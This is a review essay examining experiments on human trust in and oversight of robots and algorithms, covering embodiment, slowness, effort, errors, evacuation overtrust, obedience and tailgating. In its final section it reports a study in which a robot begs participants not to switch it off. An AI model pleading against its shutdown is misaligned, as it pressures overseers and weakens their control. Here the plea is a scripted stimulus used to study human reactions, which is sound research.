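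The pooled estimates therefore deserve more weight than the counts for average effects. But Li's most relevant finding for oversight is that robots in the room are more persuasive, and neither meta-analysis reports a pooled estimate for persuasion or compliance with requests. Bainbridge and colleagues' main result could be right even if the average effects on anthropomorphism and trust ratings are zero.

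Physical presence may also affect people's behaviour even when it doesn't affect their questionnaire answers. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis, by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on subjective ones. Their own data on engagement don't show this split, but with only five behavioural studies and an interval from −0.61 to 0.26, they can hardly rule it out. In the acceptance preprint, the type of measure did not explain the variation between studies either. The idea remains plausible because trust ratings are only loosely related to use in research on automation, but nobody has established it.

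The reviews also differ in which on-screen agents they included. Esterwood and colleagues left out studies in which the on-screen robot looked drastically different from the physical one, so their review mainly tests the effect of physical presence. The reviews by Li and by Deng and colleagues included many kinds of virtual characters. We can therefore infer little from a null result for presence about how people would treat a robot compared with a smart speaker or a chatbot.

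### Time, reliability and errors

Nearly all of these experiments measure first impressions. *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust* (2017), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, instead followed people through ten sessions over six weeks, in which they worked on a collaborative task with either a physical robot or a virtual agent. Trust rose significantly over time, but neither the level of trust nor how fast it rose depended on whether the agent was physical.

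At first, people were significantly less comfortable with the physical robot than with the virtual agent, but by the end they were more comfortable with it. A study limited to one session and a study of only experienced users would therefore have reached opposite conclusions, and averaging the two might well produce a null result with high heterogeneity. The University of Potsdam also emphasises contact with robots over their form in a press release from November 2026. Zimmermann (2026), in *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?*, reports that interaction determines whether people accept robots.

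A rise in trust over six weeks is desirable only if the robot is trustworthy. The Radboud experiment did not vary how well the agents performed, but Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues (2023) did in *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality*. They recruited 119 people online to check packages in a simulated warehouse, either on an ordinary screen or in a virtual-reality headset. An automated crane brought each package, and the participant viewed the contents through an unreliable scanner and decided whether to send or reject it. The crane then sounded an alarm if it detected the wrong item, and the participant could change the decision. Each person completed four blocks of 24 orders, in which the crane was right 100%, 91%, 75% or 50% of the time.

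The crane's reliability affected how people used its advice, but the headset did not. When the crane was 91% reliable, people became more willing to send a package if the crane stayed silent after they saw their results halfway through a block. They also became less willing to reject a package when the crane sounded the alarm, which is odd if they simply trusted it more. Rodriguez and colleagues think people were sending more packages to get through more orders.

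The scoring rewarded this. An immediate decision to send earned five points if the package was right and lost one if it was wrong. An immediate rejection earned two points if the package was wrong and nothing if it was right. Sending therefore had the higher expected score unless the probability of a wrong item was above 62.5%. After ten seconds, changes in the points had lowered this threshold to 37.5%. People in a hurry thus had a good reason, unrelated to trust or embodiment, to ignore some alarms, and an operator with a quota of rooms may be in the same position.

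Rodriguez and colleagues claim one effect of embodiment, that deferral to the crane increased significantly more in virtual reality. They counted a participant as deferring if scanning and processing a package took less than two seconds in total. But their test gives *p* = 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and its degrees of freedom imply that it used only about 27 of the 119 participants. People in headsets also picked up packages with hand controllers while the others clicked a mouse, so the two-second cutoff may not measure deferral equally well in both groups. The study used no physical robot, so it can't show how people respond to one.

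The stronger result, that people attend to reliability, agrees with a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in human-robot interaction. Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's characteristics mattered more than those of the person or the setting, and that its performance had the strongest association with trust. However, appearance and performance may not be separable. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. An expressive face may raise expectations that the robot fails to meet. If so, adding one to an unreliable robot could reduce trust in it.

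### Does a body amplify social influence?

Some researchers still argue that a body makes a machine's influence stronger, and that this is dangerous. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this could happen with robots that adapt to individual users. A robot that adjusts its behaviour in someone's home is hard to overlook or get away from. People may also be more inclined to see the adjustment as intentional or caring, and so trust it more and resist it less. For example, a reminder to take a pill might be harder to dismiss from a robot that has rolled up to the armchair than from a phone.

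Both mechanisms are plausible, and some of the evidence is consistent with them. In one healthcare study that Andriella and colleagues cite, people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. Kontogiorgos and colleagues found that people rated a robot and a smart speaker as equally trustworthy but were more willing to keep using the robot after it failed. This willingness could be useful to an operator, or it could mean that people keep using a robot when they should stop.

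Andriella and colleagues conclude that embodiment "actively amplifies" the social, cognitive and affective effects of artificial agents. This claim is too strong for evidence they call nuanced. They rely on selected studies and on Deng and colleagues' review, and leave out the pooled analyses that found no average effect. They also cite an experiment with children in which a physical body made no significant difference to attraction or involvement, and made the agent more enjoyable only when the agent used gestures.

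They also suggest that the six-week Radboud experiment reported by Van Maris and colleagues raises the possibility of "embodied persuasion", because trust in the robot rose over the sessions. But trust rose no faster with the robot than with the virtual agent. Familiarity explains the increase at least as well, and it doesn't require a body.

The best evidence cited for personalised robots is a study by Leyzberg and colleagues, in which people learned more from a robot tutor when it was in the room than when it was on a screen. But presence amplifies the benefit of personalisation only if personalised advice improves on random advice by more in the room than on a screen. The study could not test this because no group received random advice by video. Its results are equally consistent with a robot in the room adding the same small benefit to any advice.

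The pooled results don't rule out amplification either. If a body makes a good interaction better and a bad one worse, the effects could cancel out on average and leave a wide spread between studies, which is roughly what Esterwood and colleagues found. The wariness that Ayaz and colleagues reported towards expressive robots that make mistakes would also fit. But the spread has many other possible explanations, including differences in tasks, robots and questionnaires.

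A better test would have a robot give both good and bad advice, in the room and on video, and count how often people followed each. If people in the room followed more of the good advice but no more of the bad, being in the room with the robot would help an operator. If they also followed more of the bad advice, as people did when a robot in the room told them to throw away books, the operator would do better to check the robot's work from somewhere else.

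## Experiments on slow, effortful and fallible machines

A body alone seems to make little difference to trust on average, but a machine's limits might still matter. The media equation predicts that people will judge a slow or clumsy robot much as they judge a slow or clumsy colleague. Slowness is the easiest limit to test, because an experimenter can give a person and a machine the same delay and compare how people react to each.

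### Slow predictions

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies on response time with 1,928 people. In two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and consulting either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". People thought the colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than his quick ones, but that StatCast's slow predictions were less accurate. They were also more willing to use the colleague's predictions when they were slow and StatCast's when they were fast. The penalty for a slow algorithm was small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

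To explain the difference, Efendić and colleagues asked 486 people how hard it was to predict sales. About 81% said it was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. People took a slow response as a sign of effort from both the colleague and StatCast, the algorithm. The more effort they thought the colleague had made, the more accurate they thought he was, and his average rating rose from 3.34 out of seven for quick predictions to 4.85 for slow ones. Perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy for StatCast, whose rating fell slightly, from 4.91 to 4.69. If this explanation is right, people treat effort as a sign of accuracy only when the task seems hard for whoever is doing it.

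That explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but if effort were irrelevant, people should rate slow and fast predictions the same. Instead, they rate slow ones lower. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people take a delay as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

Efendić and colleagues tested the role of difficulty in two experiments with 100 people each. They told participants that a prediction was easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult, because there were only one or two. People rated slow answers to difficult questions as more accurate than fast ones. For easy questions, they rated slow answers as less accurate in one experiment and no differently in the other. Slowness still helped the human colleague more than the algorithm, and this gap was about as large as the one between hard and easy questions. The data therefore only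 partly support the researchers' conclusion that speed has a similar effect for humans and algorithms once people know how hard the task is.

If the cleaning robot pauses at the edge of a rug, an operator who thinks rugs are hard for robots may take the pause as a sign of care, even though the robot fails most on rugs. She would probably still expect it to be less accurate there, since difficulty lowered people's accuracy ratings far more than slowness raised them.

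The penalty also affected people's choices. Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for English football matches, with response times of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. The researchers assigned these times at random, so speed did not indicate accuracy. Participants picked three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. Americans, who knew less about the league, favoured them more strongly than Britons did (68% against 59%), which suggests that people rely more on speed when they have little other information.

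Two further results bear on how an operator might react to a slow machine over a whole shift. In an experiment where each person saw only fast or only slow football predictions, the gap in ratings between the two groups grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth. In another, people were more inclined to disregard an algorithm and consult a colleague when it was slow. People who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed answered much like those who saw a fast one, so it seems that slowness lowered trust rather than that speed raised it. A slow machine may have the useful side effect of prompting its operator to get a second opinion.

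### Slow chatbots

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, either to create something, such as a slogan, or to get advice, such as what to tell a coworker who can't concentrate at home. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. People rated the 2-second answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of seven) than the 9-second (6.09) or 20-second answers (6.11). They also rated the 2-second answers as less useful than the 9-second ones. According to the abstract, the 2-second answers were also rated less useful than the 20-second ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

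The delay did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot, how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied its text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it to mean that the system was thinking. Others suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people checked the answers, so the study does not show whether delays affect oversight.

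Both sets of results can be right. People may think drafting advice is harder for a machine than forecasting sales, and if so, a pause should help, according to Efendić and colleagues' account. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues didn't ask how hard people thought the tasks were. The ratings also measure different things. An answer can seem thoughtful without seeming accurate, and the trust rating, which comes closest to what Efendić and colleagues measured, barely changed. With about 80 people per delay, the chatbot experiment could easily have failed to detect a penalty as small as StatCast's.

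The studies also presented delays differently. Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants read about fast and slow predictions one after another, which invites comparison, while Tan and colleagues' participants waited through a single delay with nothing to compare it to. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first prediction each person saw in the mixed-speed studies, the algorithm's speed made no difference. Also, by 2026, many chatbots offered a slower mode that reasons for longer before answering, so users had some reason to associate waiting with quality.

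Neither experiment involved a robot, and a pause before an answer is a poor model of slow movement. An operator can watch a slow robot work and may learn something from it, but a chatbot user has nothing to watch during the wait. The experiments in which people saw less of a mind in slow-moving figures did not measure trust.

### Effort as a sign of character

Efendić and colleagues treat effort as a clue to the quality of an answer, but people also treat it as a clue to character. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 participants, which found that people consider effort morally admirable and reward it with money even when it produces nothing extra. The studies covered paid work, fitness and charitable fundraising, and the pattern held in South Korea and France. Effort also influenced whom people chose to cooperate with.

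Research2Reality reports an example from Azim Shariff, one of the psychologists behind this research, in which two factory workers make the same number of widgets of the same quality, but one finds it much harder. People tend to see the struggling worker as less competent but more moral. If people judged robots the same way, an operator could think well of a struggling robot while correctly believing it was bad at its job.

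The moral judgement has replicated more consistently than its consequences. Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, replicated it in Germany and Mexico. *See me, judge me, pay me* confirmed it for paid work but had mixed results for care. There, effort didn't affect how much pay people suggested, and people were more satisfied with an assigned partner who made less effort. So even among humans, admiring someone's hard work does not reliably make people want to work with them.

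No published study appears to have tested effort moralisation on robots. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* examined a related question, how people judge those who use AI, with 1,219 participants in three countries. Participants judged AI users less moral than people who did the same task unaided, apparently because using AI looks like less effort. An operator might therefore worry about how she will look if she hands the mopping to a robot, but that is separate from her opinion of the robot.

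The closest experiment with robots, van der Woerdt and Haselager's *When robots appear to have a mind*, builds on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people react to failure. According to Weiner, people feel sorry for a student who fails a test despite trying hard, and may offer to help. They blame a student who fails after going to a party instead of studying, because that student could have done otherwise.

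Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one version of each task, the robot seemed unable to succeed; for example, it dropped a toy giraffe on the way to a box. In the other, it seemed unwilling; for example, it threw the giraffe away. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the robot higher on agency (2.80 against 2.12) and blame (2.04 against 1.55) when it seemed unwilling, and they were more disappointed in it.

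Viewers did not feel sorrier for the robot that seemed to be trying. Sympathy averaged 2.08 for both robots, and pity and willingness to help barely differed. With about 30 people per group, a true difference in pity of up to roughly 0.4 points is still possible. Still, the result does not support the idea that people pity a clumsy machine as they pity a struggling student.

The result also fits badly with mind perception theory, which predicts that a limited robot will seem less able to act and more able to feel. The clumsy robot scored lower than the wilful one on both agency and experience, and the two ratings correlated at 0.85, so viewers hardly distinguished agency from experience. But the experiment had no competent robot for comparison, so it can't show what clumsiness does on its own.

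A robot that flings a giraffe across the room is also more surprising than lazy, and surprise may explain much of the result. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. This fits Waytz and colleagues' evidence that people see more of a mind in unpredictable machines. A cleaner test of effort would compare a robot that strains with one that gets the same result easily.

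### Mistakes and apologies

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) combined slowness, mistakes and emotional expression in one experiment. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, 21 people made a pretend omelette with a humanoid robot called BERT2, which passed them polystyrene eggs. Each person worked with three versions of the robot and then chose one as a kitchen assistant. Two of the versions dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over. One of these two, version C, was the only version that talked. It apologised and looked sad after dropping the egg, and it took about 50% longer than the others, partly because it kept asking whether the person was ready.

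| Version | Communication | Dropped an egg | Trust (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | No | 2.57 | 2.23 | 6 |
| B | Silent | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | Speech and facial expressions | Yes | 2.66 | 2.76 | 15 |

Most people preferred the slow, talkative robot, but they didn't trust it significantly more than version A, the silent one that dropped nothing. In Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), Hamacher writes that expressiveness is likely to make users trust a robot more even if it makes mistakes. That is true when the talkative robot is compared with version B, which made the same mistake in silence, but compared with version A, its expressiveness seems at best to have made up for the dropped egg.

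The experiment can't separate the effects of speech, expression and slowness, because nobody worked with a silent robot as slow as version C or with a talking one that dropped nothing. It therefore doesn't show that people like slow robots. People hardly seemed to notice the extra two minutes or so that version C took. They reported feeling less rushed with it than with version A, and three said that A seemed slow or slower than the others. Waiting may bother people less when they know what the machine is doing.

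Some participants also found it hard to turn the robot down. Version C ended by asking whether it had got the job, and participants could answer only yes or no. One man felt bad about refusing because "the robot was trying to do its job", which is about as close as these experiments come to showing effort moralisation with a machine. He also thought the robot looked sad when he refused, although its face had not changed. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. A woman told the robot that it had the job but then chose version A on the questionnaire. This is a single case, but the media equation predicts this sort of politeness.

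At least five people tried to save the falling eggs, and all of them later chose version C. Helping may have made them fonder of it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, people who imagined helping a robot thought it had more capacity for pleasure. Alternatively, the people who tried to save the eggs may have been more engaged from the start.

A more recent experiment found that expressiveness gave a robot no such protection. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied people talking face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory, and that a hidden person controlled the robot. Half of the men met a Pepper that nodded, gestured and made eye contact,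 while the others heard the same script from a motionless one.

The men picked items for survival on a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot Pepper argued for changes. The first two sessions went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply whether or not Pepper was expressive.

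Topoglu and colleagues go further and conclude that expressiveness can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but the evidence for this is weaker. Ayaz and colleagues, in an article about the same experiment for a general audience, say that errors damaged both robots' influence and people's trust in them, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. In an exploratory analysis of about 25 men who met the expressive robot, those with more of the hormone oxytocin during the errors trusted it less and took less of its advice, but this is only a correlation. The errors also always came last, when the men may have been tired, although further checks with a varied order gave a little support in the same direction.

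The loss of trust may have been appropriate, since Pepper's reasoning had become illogical and operators should stop following illogical advice. But the experiment can't show whether the men's trust fell too much or too little, because there is no correct ranking of someone's favourite paintings.

People probably reacted differently to BERT2 and Pepper because dropping an egg looks clumsy, while interrupting someone looks rude. BERT2 also used its voice and face to admit its mistake, and then tried again. The Bristol result may therefore reflect the effect of apologies, a common way of repairing trust, more than the effect of expressiveness in general.

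### Weak machines and moral restraint

The meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues examines the vulnerability of users, so it can't show whether people trust a robot more when the robot seems weak. They found that the factors researchers had studied raised trust overall, and they recommend improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be.

Even that recommendation rests on fragile statistical evidence. A model that compared the four kinds of vulnerability with each other was not significant. A second model, which treated each kind as a separate predictor, was significant. Such a model normally tests whether effects differ from zero, so it can be significant even if all four kinds matter equally.

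A robot's weakness can also make people treat it worse. University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* describes studies from 2026 in which people imagined that a cashier had charged them too little. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either a fast or a slow learner. Researchers rarely give a person and a machine the same weakness, as these studies did. People were more dishonest about the error when the robot was a slow learner, but the speed of learning made no difference with a human cashier.

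One possible reason is that reporting an error seems pointless if the machine can't learn from it. An operator could reason the same way about the robot and its radiator, and stop filing reports. The cashier studies are only limited evidence of how she would behave, though, because the customers were imagining the situation and stood to gain from staying silent.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people one of three videos of someone mistreating a robot. Viewers rated their anger over a point higher when the victim was a humanoid or another two-legged robot than when it was a spider-like machine. But the kind of mistreatment also differed between the videos. The spider-like machine lost its legs one at a time, while people laughed as they kicked the two-legged robots and pushed them over, so viewers may have been reacting to what looked like bullying.

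Many of the viewers' comments were about the people in the videos. One viewer asked whether someone who bullies a machine would also bully a child. Viewers can be angry at such people without feeling sympathy for the robot or confidence in it, and Yang and colleagues did not measure trust or supervision. All the viewers saw a robot being mistreated, so the results can't show whether harm made the robots seem more able to feel, which is the effect Wieringa and colleagues tested.

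### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives a machine the same limits as a person and measures how well people supervise it. Efendić and colleagues came closest to matching the limits, but their participants only judged predictions and chose which to use. The Turku studies gave the machine and the person the same weakness and asked participants about reporting, but only in an imagined shop.

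A direct test could have participants supervise a cleaner on ten-room shifts. Some would supervise a robot, and others an actor who moves at the same speed, gets stuck as often and leaves the same dirt behind. Each cleaner would work slowly on some shifts and briskly on others. The researchers would vary the share of rooms with planted faults, so that they could compare participants' trust with the cleaner's actual reliability. They would count the faults that participants caught, the times participants stopped a cleaner for no good reason, and the faults participants reported afterwards.

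A slow cleaner gives its supervisor more time to look, so an experiment on slowness would need to control for inspection time. The researchers could slow the cleaner down between rooms and give everyone the same number of seconds to inspect each floor. To test effort separately, they could compare a robot that whirrs and makes several attempts with one that moves smoothly and gets the same result in the same time.

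The experiment would also have to be larger than the ones with BERT2, NAO and Pepper, which had 21 to 63 participants. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

Participants should estimate the chance of a fault before each decision, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell sympathy from overtrust. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and a missed fault is harmful enough, compared with a needless stop, that an operator should step in whenever the chance is above 20%. An operator who overtrusts the robot estimates 10% and leaves it running. One who feels sorry for it correctly estimates 30%, but won't stop it until she is 50% sure there is a fault. Showing them the robot's record might correct the overtrusting operator's estimate, but the sympathetic operator's estimate is already correct.

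## Experiments on following robots and switching them off

### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just got lost. Volunteers at Georgia Tech, most of them students, came to read an article in a meeting room and fill in a survey. A wheeled robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side showed each of them the way, while a hidden researcher steered it. It took 13 people straight to the meeting room and another 13 into the wrong room first, where it went in circles.

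While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant came out to find the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction. All 26 participants followed the robot. According to Ubergizmo (2016), that count leaves out two people who stayed in the meeting room and two whom the researchers excluded for unrelated reasons.

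Robinette and colleagues then tested worse robot failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, during the fire, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (Watry, 2016) gives totals for all 42 participants, and Gizmodo gives the results for the dark room. The third row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

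| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost on the way | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down or got stuck | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The dark-room result is the most alarming, but it comes from the smallest group, only six people. Two of them squeezed past a sofa to enter the room, and two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them. With so few participants, the true share of people who would go in could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

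Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. An emergency robot might have had information that fire had blocked the front of the building, and getting lost on the way to a meeting room was only weak evidence that it lacked such information.

### Trust in the robot or in the researchers

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, discuss why the robot's mistakes made so little difference. They count 27 of 29 people as having followed or stood by the robot after a failure, one more than Watry's totals imply. Most participants said they had noticed the early mistake. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, so they may not have realised they had a choice.

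When the researchers asked people whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from having just followed the robot. If so, their answers add little evidence of trust beyond the behaviour itself.

A harder objection is that participants trusted the researchers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the team had told them it was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, so they could easily have thought that following it was the task. Volunteers who assume a university won't lead them into a real fire also lose nothing by following a bad guide. Robinette and colleagues suggested that people may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to finish. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot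 Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants rated the fire low for realism.

This objection would explain why a robot that got lost did as well as one that didn't. It fits less well with the two people who turned away from the dark room, since they too could have assumed they were safe, but two people are weak evidence.

The staged fire provides no evidence about sympathy, because participants had little reason to feel sorry for the robot. It is also weaker evidence of deference than it appears, because participants who never saw the exit sign may have had no judgement of their own to set aside. The evidence of deference is stronger for those who had heard that the robot was broken and followed it anyway.

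Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. This is compatible with participants trusting the researchers, since a robot with an official label in a building where researchers are running a study presumably gets its authority from the researchers.

### Simulated fires and crowds

People were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in simulations. In online experiments by Wagner and colleagues, participants steered through a maze and chose whether to have a robot guide them. When the maze was presented as an emergency that the participant's character might not survive, participants chose to follow the robot 50% less often after it failed once, compared with 30% less often when the stake was a $1 bonus for speed. People in the bonus version tended to keep using the robot even after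 they reported losing trust in it, so counting how many followed it would overstate their trust. Their comments suggested that they thought a bad guide was better than none.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a simulated office evacuation much like the staged one. When the robot led the way, 75% of people followed it if it had made no earlier mistake, and 60% did if it had. In the Georgia Tech hallway, all 13 people who had seen the robot get lost still followed it. If the true rate there were also 60%, the chance of that would be about one in 770, so something about the hallway made people more compliant.

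The robot's physical presence may explain the difference between the hallway and online results. But the hallway experiment also had real smoke, researchers nearby and student volunteers, whereas the online experiments drew on a much broader group. In a separate comparison that Wagner describes, people understood a robot's directions about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person, so clearer pointing probably isn't the reason. Nobody ran the hallway experiment with a loudspeaker or a lit arrow giving the same directions. Without that comparison, the result can't be credited to the robot's body, especially as the pooled comparisons of physical and on-screen robots found no average effect on trust.

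Other people had a larger effect than the robot's mistakes. When a simulated crowd ran the other way, 45% of people followed a robot that had made no mistake, and less than 12% followed one that had. In another version, robots stood at junctions and passed people from one to the next. They attracted 27% of people when there was no crowd and 2% when there was one. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in a simulation followed the crowd, and describes planned physical experiments in which accomplices ignore the robot. In the 2016 fire experiment, each participant faced the robot alone, so its result may not apply to a crowded building.

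Robots also seem to exert less peer pressure on adults than people do. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group gives obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Adults went along with a group of people but not with a group of small humanoid robots, while children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers. In the staged fire, by contrast, the robot appeared as a guide, and participants had no easy way to check whether it was right.

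### Tedious and improper requests

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) used a robot as an experimenter. Some participants took instructions from Nao, a small robot with a childlike voice that the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. Others took instructions from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The tasks were deliberately dull. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) lists singing at different pitches, clicking repeatedly on an icon, and changing "jpg" to "png" in the names of hundreds of files for 80 minutes.

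When participants tried to quit, the experimenter, human or robot, urged them to continue. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), the researchers' own account, lists four increasingly firm prompts, from a polite request for more data to a statement that the experiment required them to go on. The session ended if a participant still insisted on quitting after the last prompt. The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot, but 46% obeyed it, compared with 86% who obeyed the actor playing the human experimenter, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. This 40-percentage-point gap contradicts UM Today's summary that people obey robots as predictably as they obey humans.

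Even the 46% may not have been obeying the robot. Cormier and colleagues note that participants may attribute the robot's authority to a person behind it, and that some may assume the robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual. A participant who renames files because the university wants data is deferring to the university, not the robot. The experiment has no condition that separates obeying the robot from obeying the researchers, such as one in which the robot's instructions clearly go against what the researchers asked for.

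A follow-up study, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared a human authority, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of participants continued at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. Continuing against their own stated wish is closer to deference than anything in the fire experiment. Sympathy is an unlikely reason, because the robot did not appear to suffer if participants left.

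Unlike tedious work, some requests are improper because they could harm someone else. In a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, a home robot asked people to pour orange juice over a plant and to throw away someone's private letters. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report in *Piggybacking Robots* that participants in that experiment were significantly less likely to comply when they couldn't undo the result. This shows that participants weighed the consequences, which people who were simply obeying the experiment should have done less, but they could still have assumed that the letters were props.

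### A robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues avoided most of these problems by not telling people they were in an experiment. They put a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories whose doors open only with a swipe card. A hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers follow residents inside, and less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who did that. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and posed as a courier for a fictional company called Robot Grub. In others, it stood inside and asked to be let out.

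| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, no disguise | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, no disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a cookie courier | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone did not let the robot in when it had no apparent reason to be there. One student ran to fetch a security guard, who knew about the study and let both the student and the robot in. Another backed away and used a different door. When the robot carried cookies, which gave it an apparent reason to be there, 76% of individuals let it in, up from 19%. The robot had a body in every condition, so a visible purpose seems to matter more than having a body. The sign on the Georgia Tech robot may have had the same effect, since several participants there cited it as a reason for following.

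Booth and colleagues say that individuals were as likely to help the robot leave as to help it enter, because the difference between the 40% who helped it leave and the 19% who helped it enter was not statistically significant. With 26 people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. If people were more willing to let the robot out than in, they were paying some attention to security.

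In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. In the trials where nobody mentioned a bomb, about 51% helped. The difference is suggestive but not significant (*p* = 0.078), and the interviews may have contributed to it. According to one passage of the paper, the interviewers asked only those who helped what concerns or hesitations they had had, and asked those who refused why. According to another, everyone answered both questions. If the first is right, the question prompted helpers to think of dangers. Someone who seriously suspects a bomb and opens the door isn't trusting the robot. Booth and colleagues suggest that such people assumed somebody else would deal with it, in a building with staff and guards.

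The paper counts every robot that got in as a case of overtrust, which is too broad. Participants might have helped to be polite, and one woman said she did it for a Snapchat video. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (*r* = 0.38), a stronger correlation than Patton's average for automation use. But the interviewers asked about trust after the encounter, so people may again have been inferring their trust from their actions.

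No human asked for entry in the robot's place, so the dormitory experiment can't show whether people are more careless with robots than with humans. People can be very careless with humans. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Some students did comply with the robot when no experimenter was visible, so participants' trust in the researchers can't explain all such results, though some students may have guessed that a talking robot at Harvard was a university project.

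### Pleas to stay on

Experiments on switching robots off give people a reason to sympathise with the robot. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. Depending on the condition, the robot gave good or bad suggestions, and either offered them politely or insisted on its turn. The instructions said that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. In every condition, the robot begged to stay on when the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie to switch it off. Its speech slowed as the participant turned a dial to switch it off.

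All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable, 17.7 seconds if it had been agreeable but not clever, 15.3 seconds if it had been clever but disagreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Both intelligence and agreeableness had significant effects, but each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results "with great care".

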